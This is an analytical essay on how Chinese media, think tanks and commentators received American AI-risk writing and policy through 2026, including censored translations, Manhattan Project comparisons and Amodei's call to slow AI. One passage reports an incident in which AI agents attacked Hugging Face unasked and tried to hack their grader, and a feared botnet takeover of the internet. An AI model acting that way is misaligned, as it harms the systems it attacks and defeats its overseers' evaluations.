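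Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a translation of "The Adolescence of Technology" that, according to Duff, left out only the paragraph singling out the Communist Party as a threat. The translation kept Amodei's general argument about authoritarian governments. Truex quotes the core of that argument in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse to be as cruel as their rulers want. A government that could use AI for surveillance and repression would no longer depend on them, so its citizens might never be able to remove it.

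A reader of the Chinese translation could follow this reasoning and might well guess which government Amodei had in mind, but would not see him name it. Without the missing paragraph, he appears to be worried about tyranny anywhere. In that paragraph, he ties his worry to China, which he also wants to deprive of advanced chips.

A Chinese critic needs evidence like that paragraph to argue that Americans accept caution only if they can keep their lead. The critic has to show the same author warning about AI and insisting that China stay behind. By cutting the passages about keeping China behind, Chinese editors made American authors look more impartial than they were. Many readers who thought well of these essays had never seen the passages most likely to change their minds.

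### Why the editors cut them

Duff thinks it unlikely that the state ordered the cuts, because the originals were available and some Chinese sources discussed the passages on China openly. Authors and editors may instead have censored themselves to avoid trouble, or thought that their audience cared more about new technology than about geopolitics, or both.

Audience interest can explain why a short article on superintelligence says little about Washington and Beijing, and it helps explain why so few outlets covered "Superintelligence Strategy", an essay about deterrence. It cannot easily explain the Wall Street News translation, which kept almost all of a very long essay. Dropping one paragraph would do little to hold readers' attention, and changing "CCP" to "large state entities" would not make a sentence more interesting. Self-censorship explains both changes much better.

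An earlier study on LessWrong, which Duff cites, suggests the same thing. It covers nine Chinese pieces on "AI 2027", most of them from the first few days after its release in April 2025. They include a news article, a Zhihu thread, two videos and several blog posts. The news article was the one with AI Era's edited timeline, and it went from WeChat to Sina Finance and then to The Paper. AI Era therefore probably made the cut before the article reached The Paper, which is state-owned. One of the videos was a long excerpt from a podcast with two of the scenario's authors, and it ended before the section on the race with China.

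Writers with smaller audiences were bolder. One blogger, whose site ran on WordPress, a platform that is difficult to use from mainland China, described the Chinese espionage and treacherous Chinese AI in the original but called China "East Big". Another covered model theft and even Taiwan under a headline that called the scenario science fiction. That post had 24 views as of 18 April 2025. The omissions look more like writers guessing at a limit that nobody had set for them than just a lack of interest in geopolitics, since even those who covered it used a nickname or a fictional label.

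The LessWrong post, the earlier of the two studies, found little engagement with "AI 2027", whereas Duff estimates more than a million readers. Much of the difference may come from timing, since the post's count stopped after a few weeks. The post also had no readership figures for Sina Finance or The Paper. It covers only nine pieces, and even Duff's larger sample does not support precise conclusions about Chinese opinion.

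### Readers who saw the rivalry

The Zhihu thread in the earlier study is very different from the neutral articles. It had more than 155,000 views and at least 36 answers, and many respondents seem to have read "AI 2027" in English. They repeatedly complained that "AI 2027" cast China as the villain. One user asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Others suspected that the scenario was meant to influence American policy rather than to be a real forecast.

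That last suspicion is an early form of the insincerity claim. Ordinary readers were voicing it in April 2025, more than a year before the state press made similar arguments about American AI companies. They had some reason to suspect a political purpose, since people who publish such scenarios usually want to influence governments. But an author can hope to change policy with a forecast and still believe it. One user who replied took "AI 2027" more seriously than the others did because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well.

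The thread also shows that Zhihu users could complain freely about American bias against China. Editors, however, avoided repeating what Americans had written about the Communist Party, so the suspicion could spread more easily than some of the best evidence for it.

By September 2026, suspicion of American safety talk had spread considerably. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, had gone viral. Liu warned against letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI and argued for making such systems cheap and open to everyone. The online reaction was overwhelmingly supportive. Commenters dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism, and some called his company "techno-fascist", whereas AI Era had described him as gentle and elegant eight months earlier.

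Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing misread American motives. They follow the same blogs, papers and social media as their American counterparts, but look to company accounts and opinion polls for the real reasons behind what people say. They expect to find a coordinated plan against China, and overlook how sincerely many Americans hold their views and how much they quarrel with one another. Zhang says Chinese engineers had long assumed they shared their American colleagues' outlook, and were furious to discover that some of those colleagues believed they were fighting a new Cold War.

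In the summer of 2026, Zhang explained Amodei's position to a Chinese attendee at a machine learning conference in Seoul. Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarian rule, expects AI to bring enormous power, and therefore wants democracies to have it first. The attendee, who reads AI papers and works closely with researchers, was baffled and asked whether that was really all. This is a single anecdote, but it fits what Duff found. Editors in the Chinese technology press had left the argument out so often that someone who knew American AI mainly through their coverage could easily have missed it. People who come across the argument late and from a hostile source may also be more inclined to think that someone hid it from them.

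Zhang's broader explanation is that Chinese analysts inherited a conspiratorial outlook from the Maoist decades. This is much harder to test, and many Americans who inherited no such outlook also suspect that AI companies exaggerate risks for commercial reasons.

Zhang and Duff describe different things, so their accounts do not contradict each other. Duff counted how articles presented four essays, up to early 2026. Zhang describes how analysts and engineers judged the people behind such essays several months later, when the dispute over slowing AI had begun. By then the state press had stopped leaving China out of its coverage of such essays. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's September essay.

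### Guancha connects Aschenbrenner to the commission

On 20 September 2026, Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, brought several of these American texts together in *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026) ("'China must not catch up': America's AI giants are becoming more and more hawkish"). The article largely retells one in the British newspaper The Guardian, which seems to be the piece that the technology site ChinaTechNews carried the day before as *China bogeyman looms large over American firms’ AI doomsday scenario* (2026). As with China Daily's article on the commission, much of the criticism came from a Western critic. Guancha credits some of the judgments to The Guardian or named experts and leaves others unsourced, so its Chinese readers cannot always tell whose judgment they are reading.

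The article begins by observing that many American AI executives and researchers seem to worry more about China's rise than about AI destroying humanity. It describes an odd alliance between AI safety advocates and neoconservatives, who share a fear of China. Its most useful example is Anthropic, which spent millions of dollars lobbying for regulation and safety measures but said it would strongly oppose any policy that gave China a chance to overtake the United States. This position nearly defines the conditional-caution claim, which can be true even if no one at Anthropic is lying about the risks.

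One of the experts says that by calling for both strict chip controls and safety agreements, Anthropic has tied AI safety to economic competition, although the two could be discussed separately. This can be true whatever Anthropic intended, and it gives Chinese officials a practical reason to distrust the company's safety proposals.

In its own conclusion, Guancha accuses Silicon Valley and American politicians of playing up the "China threat" to distract the public from problems at home, such as misuse of AI and security failures by OpenAI's models. This differs from the usual charge that Americans talk about AI risk to hide a wish for dominance. Guancha's version treats at least some of the dangers as real, so a reader cannot use it to show that the warnings are invented.

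The alliance is also looser than the opening suggests. Guancha reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports the use of Chinese models and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind rarely speaks about China. It places Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, among the most extreme hawks because he would accept air strikes on foreign data centers. But Yudkowsky proposed this in 2023 to enforce a worldwide halt that would also have shut down the big American training runs, so he is a poor example of someone protecting the American lead.

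Midway through the article, Guancha describes Aschenbrenner's call for the United States to reach superintelligence before China. It then writes, without citing a source, that a few months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission "adopted the relevant logic" (采纳相关逻辑) and recommended an AGI Manhattan Project to Congress.

### Whether the commission drew on the essay

Aschenbrenner published his essay on 4 June 2024, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes its report as current to 11 October, so the commissioners had four months to read the essay and borrow from it.

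The report offers little to confirm that they did. Its recommendation doesn't mention Aschenbrenner, and neither do the findings or introduction of its technology chapter. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says the chapter draws on a hearing on emerging technologies, consultations with experts and research in open sources. The hearing took place in February 2024, before the essay existed. The consultations and research could have included the essay, but even an endnote citing it would show only that a staff member had read it.

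Commissioner Michael Kuiken gave his own reasons to Axios in February 2025, saying that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies, and he brought up the space race and the Apollo program. Someone could have reached these views by reading "Situational Awareness" or by spending years on American competition with China.

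Both documents may also have drawn on an older idea. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a national AI program against Chinese spies, Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner made the idea widely known.

People other than Aschenbrenner also took such ideas to Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, had argued for years that the United States was in an AI race with China. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement urging the president to win the "AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in an essay against AI safety regulation, which ranked Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI. His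 essay fits poorly with the Chinese suspicion that safety talk hides a pursuit of dominance, because he used the threat from China to argue against safety rules.

The commissioners may plausibly have taken their idea from Aschenbrenner's essay, but the public evidence is mostly timing and resemblance, so "adopted" is too strong a word. Even proof of influence would do little to support the claim that his warnings were insincere. If the commissioners did take the idea from him, they kept the race with China and dropped his warnings about losing control of AI. That would show how easily people in Washington can take up one part of his essay without the other, but not whether he believed the warnings.

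### Few other readings of the same kind

Few other Chinese texts treat "Situational Awareness" as evidence of American aims. The closest is an answer in the Zhihu thread of April 2025, written by a user who spoke only for themselves. The user placed "AI 2027" within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" in the circles around OpenAI, treating the essays as the work of a group with a shared program. The same user criticized the scenario's hostility to China, particularly over chip controls, and doubted its assumptions about how hard AI systems are to align with human intentions. Others in the thread also referred to Aschenbrenner.

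Later Chinese criticism of American AI warnings often does not rely on Aschenbrenner. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, an essay of 5 October for the newsletter China Tech Bite, Zhou (2026) explains the American debate as a struggle over who gets to define "safety" and write the industry's rules. Zhou sees interests at work among both the AI labs that warn of the risks and the hardware companies that dismiss them. On this view, Anthropic's warnings and chip sellers' reassurances both deserve suspicion.

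## Chinese objections to the nuclear comparison

Donald Trump gave the Manhattan Project comparison official standing on 24 November 2025, when he signed an executive order titled "Launching the Genesis Mission". Before then, Chinese critics who quoted the phrase were quoting an advisory commission, a think tank, a senator or an essayist. The order combines decades of federal research data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experimental facilities in one platform, and enlists technology companies to help run it. Li Yan (2025) explains in *America's Genesis Mission* that the government hopes for breakthroughs in nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The government calls the mission the largest consolidation of federal scientific resources since the Apollo program and likens it to the Manhattan Project.

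The Genesis Mission aims to apply AI to science, so it is not an AGI Manhattan Project in the commission's sense. But it led Chinese analysts to examine the Manhattan Project comparison, and several rejected it for reasons that partly conflict.

### Li Yan on the Genesis Mission

Li directs the institute for technology and cyber security at the state think tank CICIR and wrote the article for the website China-US Focus. Li accepts much of the program, agreeing that the government has to fill the gap left by private companies, which avoid long-term basic research, and that pooling data and computing power is a sensible way to do it. But Li says the United States wants the program to "solidify its dominance in AI". According to Li, Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen showed Washington that withholding chips was not enough.

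Li's claim that the order acknowledges American science is behind China's looks doubtful. Two paragraphs earlier, Li notes that Trump named no country, so the comparison with China is probably Li's own.

Li's first objection to the label is that circumstances have changed since the 1940s. The United States and its allies built the bomb in secret, during a war, to beat Nazi Germany. Li argues that technology, talent and capital now move freely and that no country can monopolize a technology. The AI contest covers everything from research and hardware to industrial use, and Li expects a "protracted war", a phrase that Chinese readers know from Mao Zedong's lectures of 1938. On this view, copying the Manhattan Project today would be like planting a southern fruit in the north.

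The history of the atomic bomb supports Li's argument about monopoly even more strongly than the article suggests. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project passed on its designs, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. If wartime secrecy preserved the American monopoly for only four years, a lead in AI could be even shorter. But Li exaggerates how freely technology moves in an open world, since the same article mentions China's restricted access to advanced chips.

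Li also argues that the technologies differ. The Manhattan Project's scientists had a defined set of physical and engineering problems, and solving them produced a bomb. AI advances through repeated improvements in data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from use across society. Chinese developers found better algorithms while they were short of chips, which Li takes as proof that progress does not depend on computing power alone. Li concludes that building a central national platform would mean underestimating how scattered innovation is.

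This argument works well against the Genesis Mission, whose goals are as different as fusion and semiconductors. It works less well against the 2024 proposals, which Li does not discuss, because they have a single goal, a system that outperforms people. To answer Aschenbrenner in particular, Li would have to show that no intelligence explosion is coming, but the article says only that AI is at an early stage and hard to predict.

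Li's last objections are practical. The mission needs steady money for many years, but the Trump administration has cut federal research funding heavily, and Trump's time in office is limited. The mission is supposed to help solve America's energy problems, but training models and running automated experiments will use a great deal of electricity, on an aging grid that already falls short in some regions. Government agencies, national laboratories, private universities and technology companies would also have to share data and intellectual property that they normally guard.

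An American budget analyst could have raised any of these objections. Li concludes that the label is "little more than a political rallying point", which may hide the real difficulties, a fairly mild accusation of sloganeering. Li doesn't discuss American safety warnings, so the article supports the claim that the United States seeks dominance but offers no evidence on whether its safety talk is insincere. The article also shows that China's state think tanks had no common position on the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since the CCID expert had recommended the project's concentration of resources to other governments a year earlier.

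### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the city government, compares the two countries without referring to the bomb. *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026) begins with a dispute among engineers. Some think AGI requires a new understanding of intelligence, while much of the industry expects to reach it by making current models larger. Lu thinks both camps leave too little to the state. Nobody knows which technical route will succeed, when AGI will arrive or what it will do to society, and companies left to the market may all commit to the same route. Lu therefore argues that governments should keep several routes affordable and the risks manageable, without choosing among the routes.

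Lu calls the American approach a "model-centric path", in which Washington concentrates resources on making the leading models more capable, relies on a handful of large companies for the engineering, and hopes that their lead will set the world's standards. Lu counts the Genesis Mission as part of this path and traces the path back to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 Obama administration report. This history is oversimplified, because the report said that general AI was at least decades away and that long-term worries about it should have little effect on policy.

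Lu describes China as following a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state builds computing networks and data systems, opens up places to use AI, and coordinates government departments so that AI spreads through the economy. One example is a January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing. On this path, AGI becomes a basic capability that the country develops and absorbs over time, with no single endpoint. Lu notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

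Lu sees "no simplistic hierarchy of superiority or inferiority" between the American and Chinese paths and describes both as rational choices. In Lu's account, the American path is more innovative and gives the country more influence abroad, but it could lock the industry into one technical approach, and the concentration of data and computing power makes ethical and security problems worse. The Chinese path is more stable and easier to control, but as it grows, coordination takes more resources, and breakthroughs are harder to predict.

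The paper's even tone suits the Tsinghua University collection in which it also appeared, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. The collection opens with the agreement that Xi Jinping and Trump reached in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, and scholars who want that dialogue to succeed have little reason to call the American path a plot. Still, Lu's explanation, that Americans concentrate on frontier models because their companies are strong there, is a serious alternative to suspecting a hidden motive.

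Li and Lu criticize the United States for opposite reasons. Li objects that Washington is trying to direct innovation from a central platform, while Lu objects that it leaves too much to a few companies and describes China's government as the more active one. If a Manhattan Project means a government assembling people, money and equipment for a national purpose, China as Lu describes it is closer to one than the United States is. Unlike the original project, however, Lu's China spreads its resources over thousands of uses instead of concentrating them on one.

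### "Nuclear energy" or "nuclear weapons"

A month later, on 23 July 2026, the party newspaper Global Times addressed the nuclear comparison directly in an editorial titled *社评：“核能”还是“核武”？中美AI比的是什么* ("'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'? What China and the US are competing over in AI"). The comparison came from an opinion piece in The New York Times, whose author wrote that the United States treats frontier AI as a nuclear weapon, immensely destructive and needing close guarding, while China treats it as nuclear energy, a manageable technology that everyone should be able to share and sell. The editorial writer finds the metaphor interesting and "not necessarily precise" (未必精确), but bases the whole argument on it.

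According to the editorial, some people in the West believe that advanced AI will give whoever controls it an overwhelming military, economic and intelligence advantage. They conclude that they must stay ahead by any means, keep the technology from leaking and contain anyone who catches up. The writer blames this thinking for export controls on chips, tighter restrictions on access to American models, and hostility to open-source AI. The writer objects most to its exclusivity, the assumption that a country is safe only when it has a monopoly and that a rival's progress is its own loss. During the Cold War, such thinking at least maintained a balance of terror. But AI spreads much faster than nuclear technology, and copying or retraining a model costs almost nothing, so the writer expects the same thinking to split the world into hostile camps.

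The editorial uses nuclear energy as its model for a better policy. Nuclear energy also carries great risks, but people chose to manage them with international standards, shared technology and safety regulation. The writer adds that China does not deny that AI is risky, and that it releases open models such as Kimi K3 because a technology gets stronger when more people use and improve it.

The comparison with nuclear energy is less favorable to open models than Global Times assumes. Countries that share reactors do so under inspection and account for their nuclear fuel, and suppliers, including China, restrict exports of equipment that could also make bomb material. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded an open model, nobody can inspect it in the same way, and its developer cannot take it back. If a model can be copied for almost nothing, a dangerous one is also harder to contain than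 a dangerous reactor, which strengthens the case for guarding it. Aschenbrenner modeled his offer to China on the same postwar nuclear arrangements, so the comparison can justify an American-led order as easily as the open one that Global Times prefers.

The editorial also fits poorly with the view that the American warnings are fake. People who guard AI like a nuclear weapon presumably believe it is dangerous. The writer attributes American policy to a mistaken belief about power, and mistaken beliefs are usually sincere. Only the description of AI as a chip in a struggle for hegemony suggests a more cynical motive, and even there the charge is that Americans want to lead. Like Ding Gang the year before, the writer regards technology as neutral and does not consider loss of control.

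### Zhou Deyu's "Oppenheimer moment"

The Guancha columnist Zhou Deyu thinks the Manhattan Project is a good model, but one the United States can no longer follow. Zhou's column of 6 September 2026 is titled *AI的“奥本海默时刻”？第一次是悲剧，第二次是笑剧* ("AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'? The first time as tragedy, the second as farce"), after Karl Marx's remark about history repeating itself. It begins with an outage three days earlier that stopped services at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for more than three hours. Zhou suspects a fault in the companies' shared infrastructure, and takes the outage as a reminder that AI depends on physical things people tend to forget.

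Much of the column is about Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*. Zhou writes that the film becomes a story about the present if viewers replace the bomb with AI, McCarthyism with the Trump administration, and the Soviet arms race with the "new Cold War" against China. In the film, Oppenheimer hopes that Hitler's antisemitism will deprive German physicists of support. Zhou thinks Nolan meant this as a reference to Trump's treatment of scientists. He finds it more apt in 2026 than when the film came out, with the administration attacking universities, some American scientists moving abroad, and new visa rules threatening the supply of foreign talent that AI companies rely on.

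Zhou, however, attributes the American bomb mainly to industrial strength. Zhou argues that Germany lacked America's resources and would have lost the race even if it had treated its physicists better. Germany was ahead in rocketry and still lost the war. The United States could build Los Alamos and the other sites quickly because it was then the world's leading industrial power. Zhou argues that it no longer is, and that everyone knows which country could do the same today. As evidence of decline, the column cites a General Dynamics plant that had failed to produce artillery shells after two years, and data centers that compete with residents for electricity.

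Zhou is closer than Li to the facts about the original Manhattan Project, which was a feat of mass production as much as a single breakthrough. Most of its money went into enormous plants for enriching uranium and producing plutonium, and without those plants the scientists at Los Alamos would have had no fissile material for a bomb.

Zhou's conclusion about the present is harder to accept. In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the four largest American cloud companies' planned spending for the year at $650 billion and said their data centers were reaching gigawatt scale. The United States can therefore still build quickly, at least where investors expect a return. Zhou's point about supplies is stronger. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that most AI chips come from Taiwan and that moving these supply chains to the United States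 would take years. Until then, a national project built from existing components could bring Chinese sabotage devices into its own data centers.

Li and Zhou both predict trouble for the Genesis Mission, but for incompatible reasons. Li thinks the Manhattan Project method no longer suits the technology, in which case Chinese industry would not make it work either. Zhou thinks the method suits the technology well enough and hints that China is the country to use it.

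### The CNAS report on a Chinese AGI

While these authors argued about a label, an American think tank considered what Washington should do if China were about to reach AGI first. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on 27 August 2026. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI exists or soon will, and works out how it could affect relations between the two powers.

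None of the report's nine recommendations is to attack Chinese data centers. The closest is that the US government hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first. Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and he writes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for whichever country builds it.

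Stokes does include strikes among the options he considers. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his suggestion that the country in second place could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and his remark that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions". The French technology site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his warning that this would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Stokes therefore asks officials to study and rehearse the decision, not to bomb anything. The distinction matters, but it may not reassure a Chinese reader much, because an exercise to test when to intervene assumes that the time to do so might be now.

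On 4 September, Guancha ran the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* ("'Extremely reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centers"), but the article's opening sentence more accurately describes a report that "publicly discusses" such strikes. The phrase "extremely reckless" comes from William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. In a text carried the same day by the Chinese-language Canadian site Huaqiao, the writer concedes that a think tank report is not a government decision, but argues that discussing strikes openly poisons the atmosphere, and objects to turning technology into a weapon.

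According to that text, Stokes told an online audience on 3 September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this work to how officials in an earlier era learned about nuclear weapons, reasoning backward from the science to the policy. He was recommending a way of studying the problem, but Chinese coverage soon treated the remark as evidence that Americans regard AGI as a bomb.

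Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, described the report as part of an American trend to "weaponize" AGI and to contain it as if it were a nuclear weapon, in a video for the Shanghai news service Kankan News on 5 September. Peng said that nuclear weapons really are weapons, but AGI will be the foundation of almost all future technology, much like the internet, which nobody would call a weapon. Peng concluded that the United States had become impatient in the AI race.

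The internet is a general technology, but it is a poor example of a peaceful one. It grew out of a network the Pentagon paid for, and armed forces now use it to attack each other's power grids and communications. A technology that supports a whole economy can still frighten a rival. Civilian use has not always protected nuclear technology either. Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in 1981 because it feared what Iraq might do with it.

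Chinese officers take the military side of AGI seriously too. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, both of the National Defense University, wrote an article for the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, on how AGI could change warfare. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system. Their article undermines the idea that only Americans think about AGI in terms of war, though it doesn't prove that China has a weapons program.

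Hu Xijin, the former editor-in-chief of Global Times, reacted more aggressively on 9 September, four days before he joined the dispute over slowing AI. He read the CNAS report alongside American statements from the previous day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI. American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of extracting data from American models, and the CIA's deputy director had called private Chinese technology firms legitimate targets for espionage. Hu granted that the report was not American policy, but he thought it exposed the deeper impulses of America's strategic elite and that they would use any means to preserve their technological hegemony, above all in AI.

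He asked Chinese commentators and think tanks to threaten in return that the Chinese military would strike targets on American soil if the United States ever bombed Chinese data centers. He also advised leading Chinese AI experts not to travel to the United States for now. In the same column, he wrote that the two countries need to communicate and can avoid a collision, reasoning that only those who dare to fight can make peace.

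Peng rejects the nuclear comparison, but Hu reasons as if it were correct. He treats data centers as strategic targets and wants to protect them by threatening retaliation, as nuclear powers do with their own territory. He also infers too much about motive. One think tank's list of options, next to a recommendation for talks with Beijing, is thin evidence of what a whole elite is prepared to do, although the statements by serving officials are stronger evidence for the dominance claim. None of this evidence bears on whether Americans who warn about AI are sincere. Stokes includes loss of control over AI among the ways AGI could affect the rivalry, but he wants officials to rehearse an intervention meant to stop China from getting AGI first.

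### Whether China follows a different path

Most of these objections contrast an America obsessed with building a single decisive machine with a China that patiently puts AI to work. This contrast has support outside China. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke found no sign of a Chinese investment in AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made it a national target. They concluded that the race to AGI was mainly between American companies, which used the threat of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

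Stokes was more cautious a year later. He called China's approach a "messy and still-developing mix" and wrote that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. The difference between the two assessments may reflect a change in China as much as a disagreement.

The contrast is weaker at the level of companies. Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor who regularly exchanges views with government ministries, defends it in his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*. He compares Americans waiting for superintelligence to Daoists seeking immortality, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs. But he admits that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, are also pursuing general-purpose AI. The same month, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only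 a beginning and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Chinese laboratories are also close to the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes China as an "aggressive fast follower" whose leading models tend to trail American ones by months and cost far less.

China's path may not be entirely a choice. Chan told the committee that Chinese laboratories lack computing power, partly because of American export controls and partly because they have less capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. A company that cannot buy enough chips for an enormous model has good reason to make small models efficient and look for paying customers. The approach that Li and the Global Times writer treat as wisdom about how technology develops may partly be a response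 to a shortage.

A shortage of chips cannot fully explain China's emphasis on industrial use, which is older than the main chip controls. The State Council's 2017 plan linked AI to industry five years before Washington restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A fair test would be whether Chinese companies, given all the chips they want, use most of the additional computing power for ever larger models. If they do, the philosophical contrast was mostly due to limited chip supply.

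State support is the weakest part of the contrast. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no Chinese Manhattan Project, but they also describe government plans to supply more computing power and data to large and small companies. Chinese governments therefore concentrate resources on AI, but mainly to promote its use.

Di shows how such a policy can also serve ambition. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad, even at a loss, with what he calls a "land-grabbing" mentality (跑马圈地). His plan includes open models, which he compares to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside, because they bring foreign developers over to the Chinese side and frustrate American hopes of a monopoly. The Global Times editorial presents the same openness as a gift to humanity. An American could quote Di to argue that Chinese talk of sharing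 masks a plan for dominance, but the evidence would be as weak as Hu Xijin's.

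## The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI

The commission that proposed an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024 wanted an American lead but did not warn about AI. Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead and did warn about AI, but he did not run a laboratory. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI laboratory Anthropic, published an essay that warned of catastrophe, urged the industry to slow down and asked Washington to keep China behind. Chinese critics responded within a day, and over the next three weeks some of them made the fullest case yet that American safety talk masks a wish for dominance.

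### The dangers Amodei described

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of the loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He had warned of such dangers before, but in January he still thought slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026) points out this change of position in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, an introduction to a French translation of the September essay.

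Amodei gives two reasons for slowing AI. The first is that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second is an incident at OpenAI that alarmed him, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

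His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

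"Pacing" in this plan does not mean halting the training of new models. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call on the day it appeared. Both compete with Amodei, so their support made it harder to dismiss the essay as one company's sales pitch. Chinese critics still directed almost all their criticism at Amodei, who had made China part of his plan.

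### The condition about China

Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without giving up "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Reuters reported the condition more strictly, saying that democracies should slow down only as far as American companies can keep their lead over China. Chen (2026) repeats Reuters's account in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

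Amodei wants Washington to refuse China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them because he says a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also wants a crackdown on smuggling and on the remote use of data centers outside China, action against distillation (training a model on the output of a rival's model), and better protection of model weights against theft. Yet he writes that worldwide pacing "will require cooperation with China".

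Amodei's demands fit together better than most of his critics allowed. He hopes to gain a year or two, but Hu Xijin put the American lead that week at only three to six months. If the United States may slow down only as long as it stays ahead, a six-month lead allows less than six months of delay. A longer delay requires either that China slow down too or that American controls hold it back, and Amodei asks for both. The chip controls therefore serve safety in his plan by gaining time, and they also shift much of the burden of American caution to China.

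Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described how Beijing would see the problem. If the Americans want China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" If the Chinese government accepted the whole plan, it would slow its laboratories while the chip controls slowed them further, with no promise that the controls would ever end.

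Aschenbrenner wanted to make China an offer only once American victory was certain. Amodei's condition is looser. He writes that his three steps need not happen strictly in order, which leaves room for early talks with Beijing. Still, his plan is the clearest example so far of what the conditional-caution claim describes.

Amodei did not hide this condition. Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, a hostile American newsletter article, quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Chinese readers also had reason to expect it, because Anthropic had written in a policy paper of 14 May that democracies must lead in AI. The company also praised export controls there for defending democracies' advantage in computing power. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026),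 an article from a Chinese state newspaper, called that paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it asked for tougher measures when it could have asked for dialogue. The headline attributed Anthropic's push to anxiety, which suggests that the company fears competition, not necessarily that it is dishonest about AI.

### What the ministries said

A reporter asked about the essay at the Foreign Ministry's regular briefing on Monday, 14 September. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked all parties to promote the open and inclusive development of AI.

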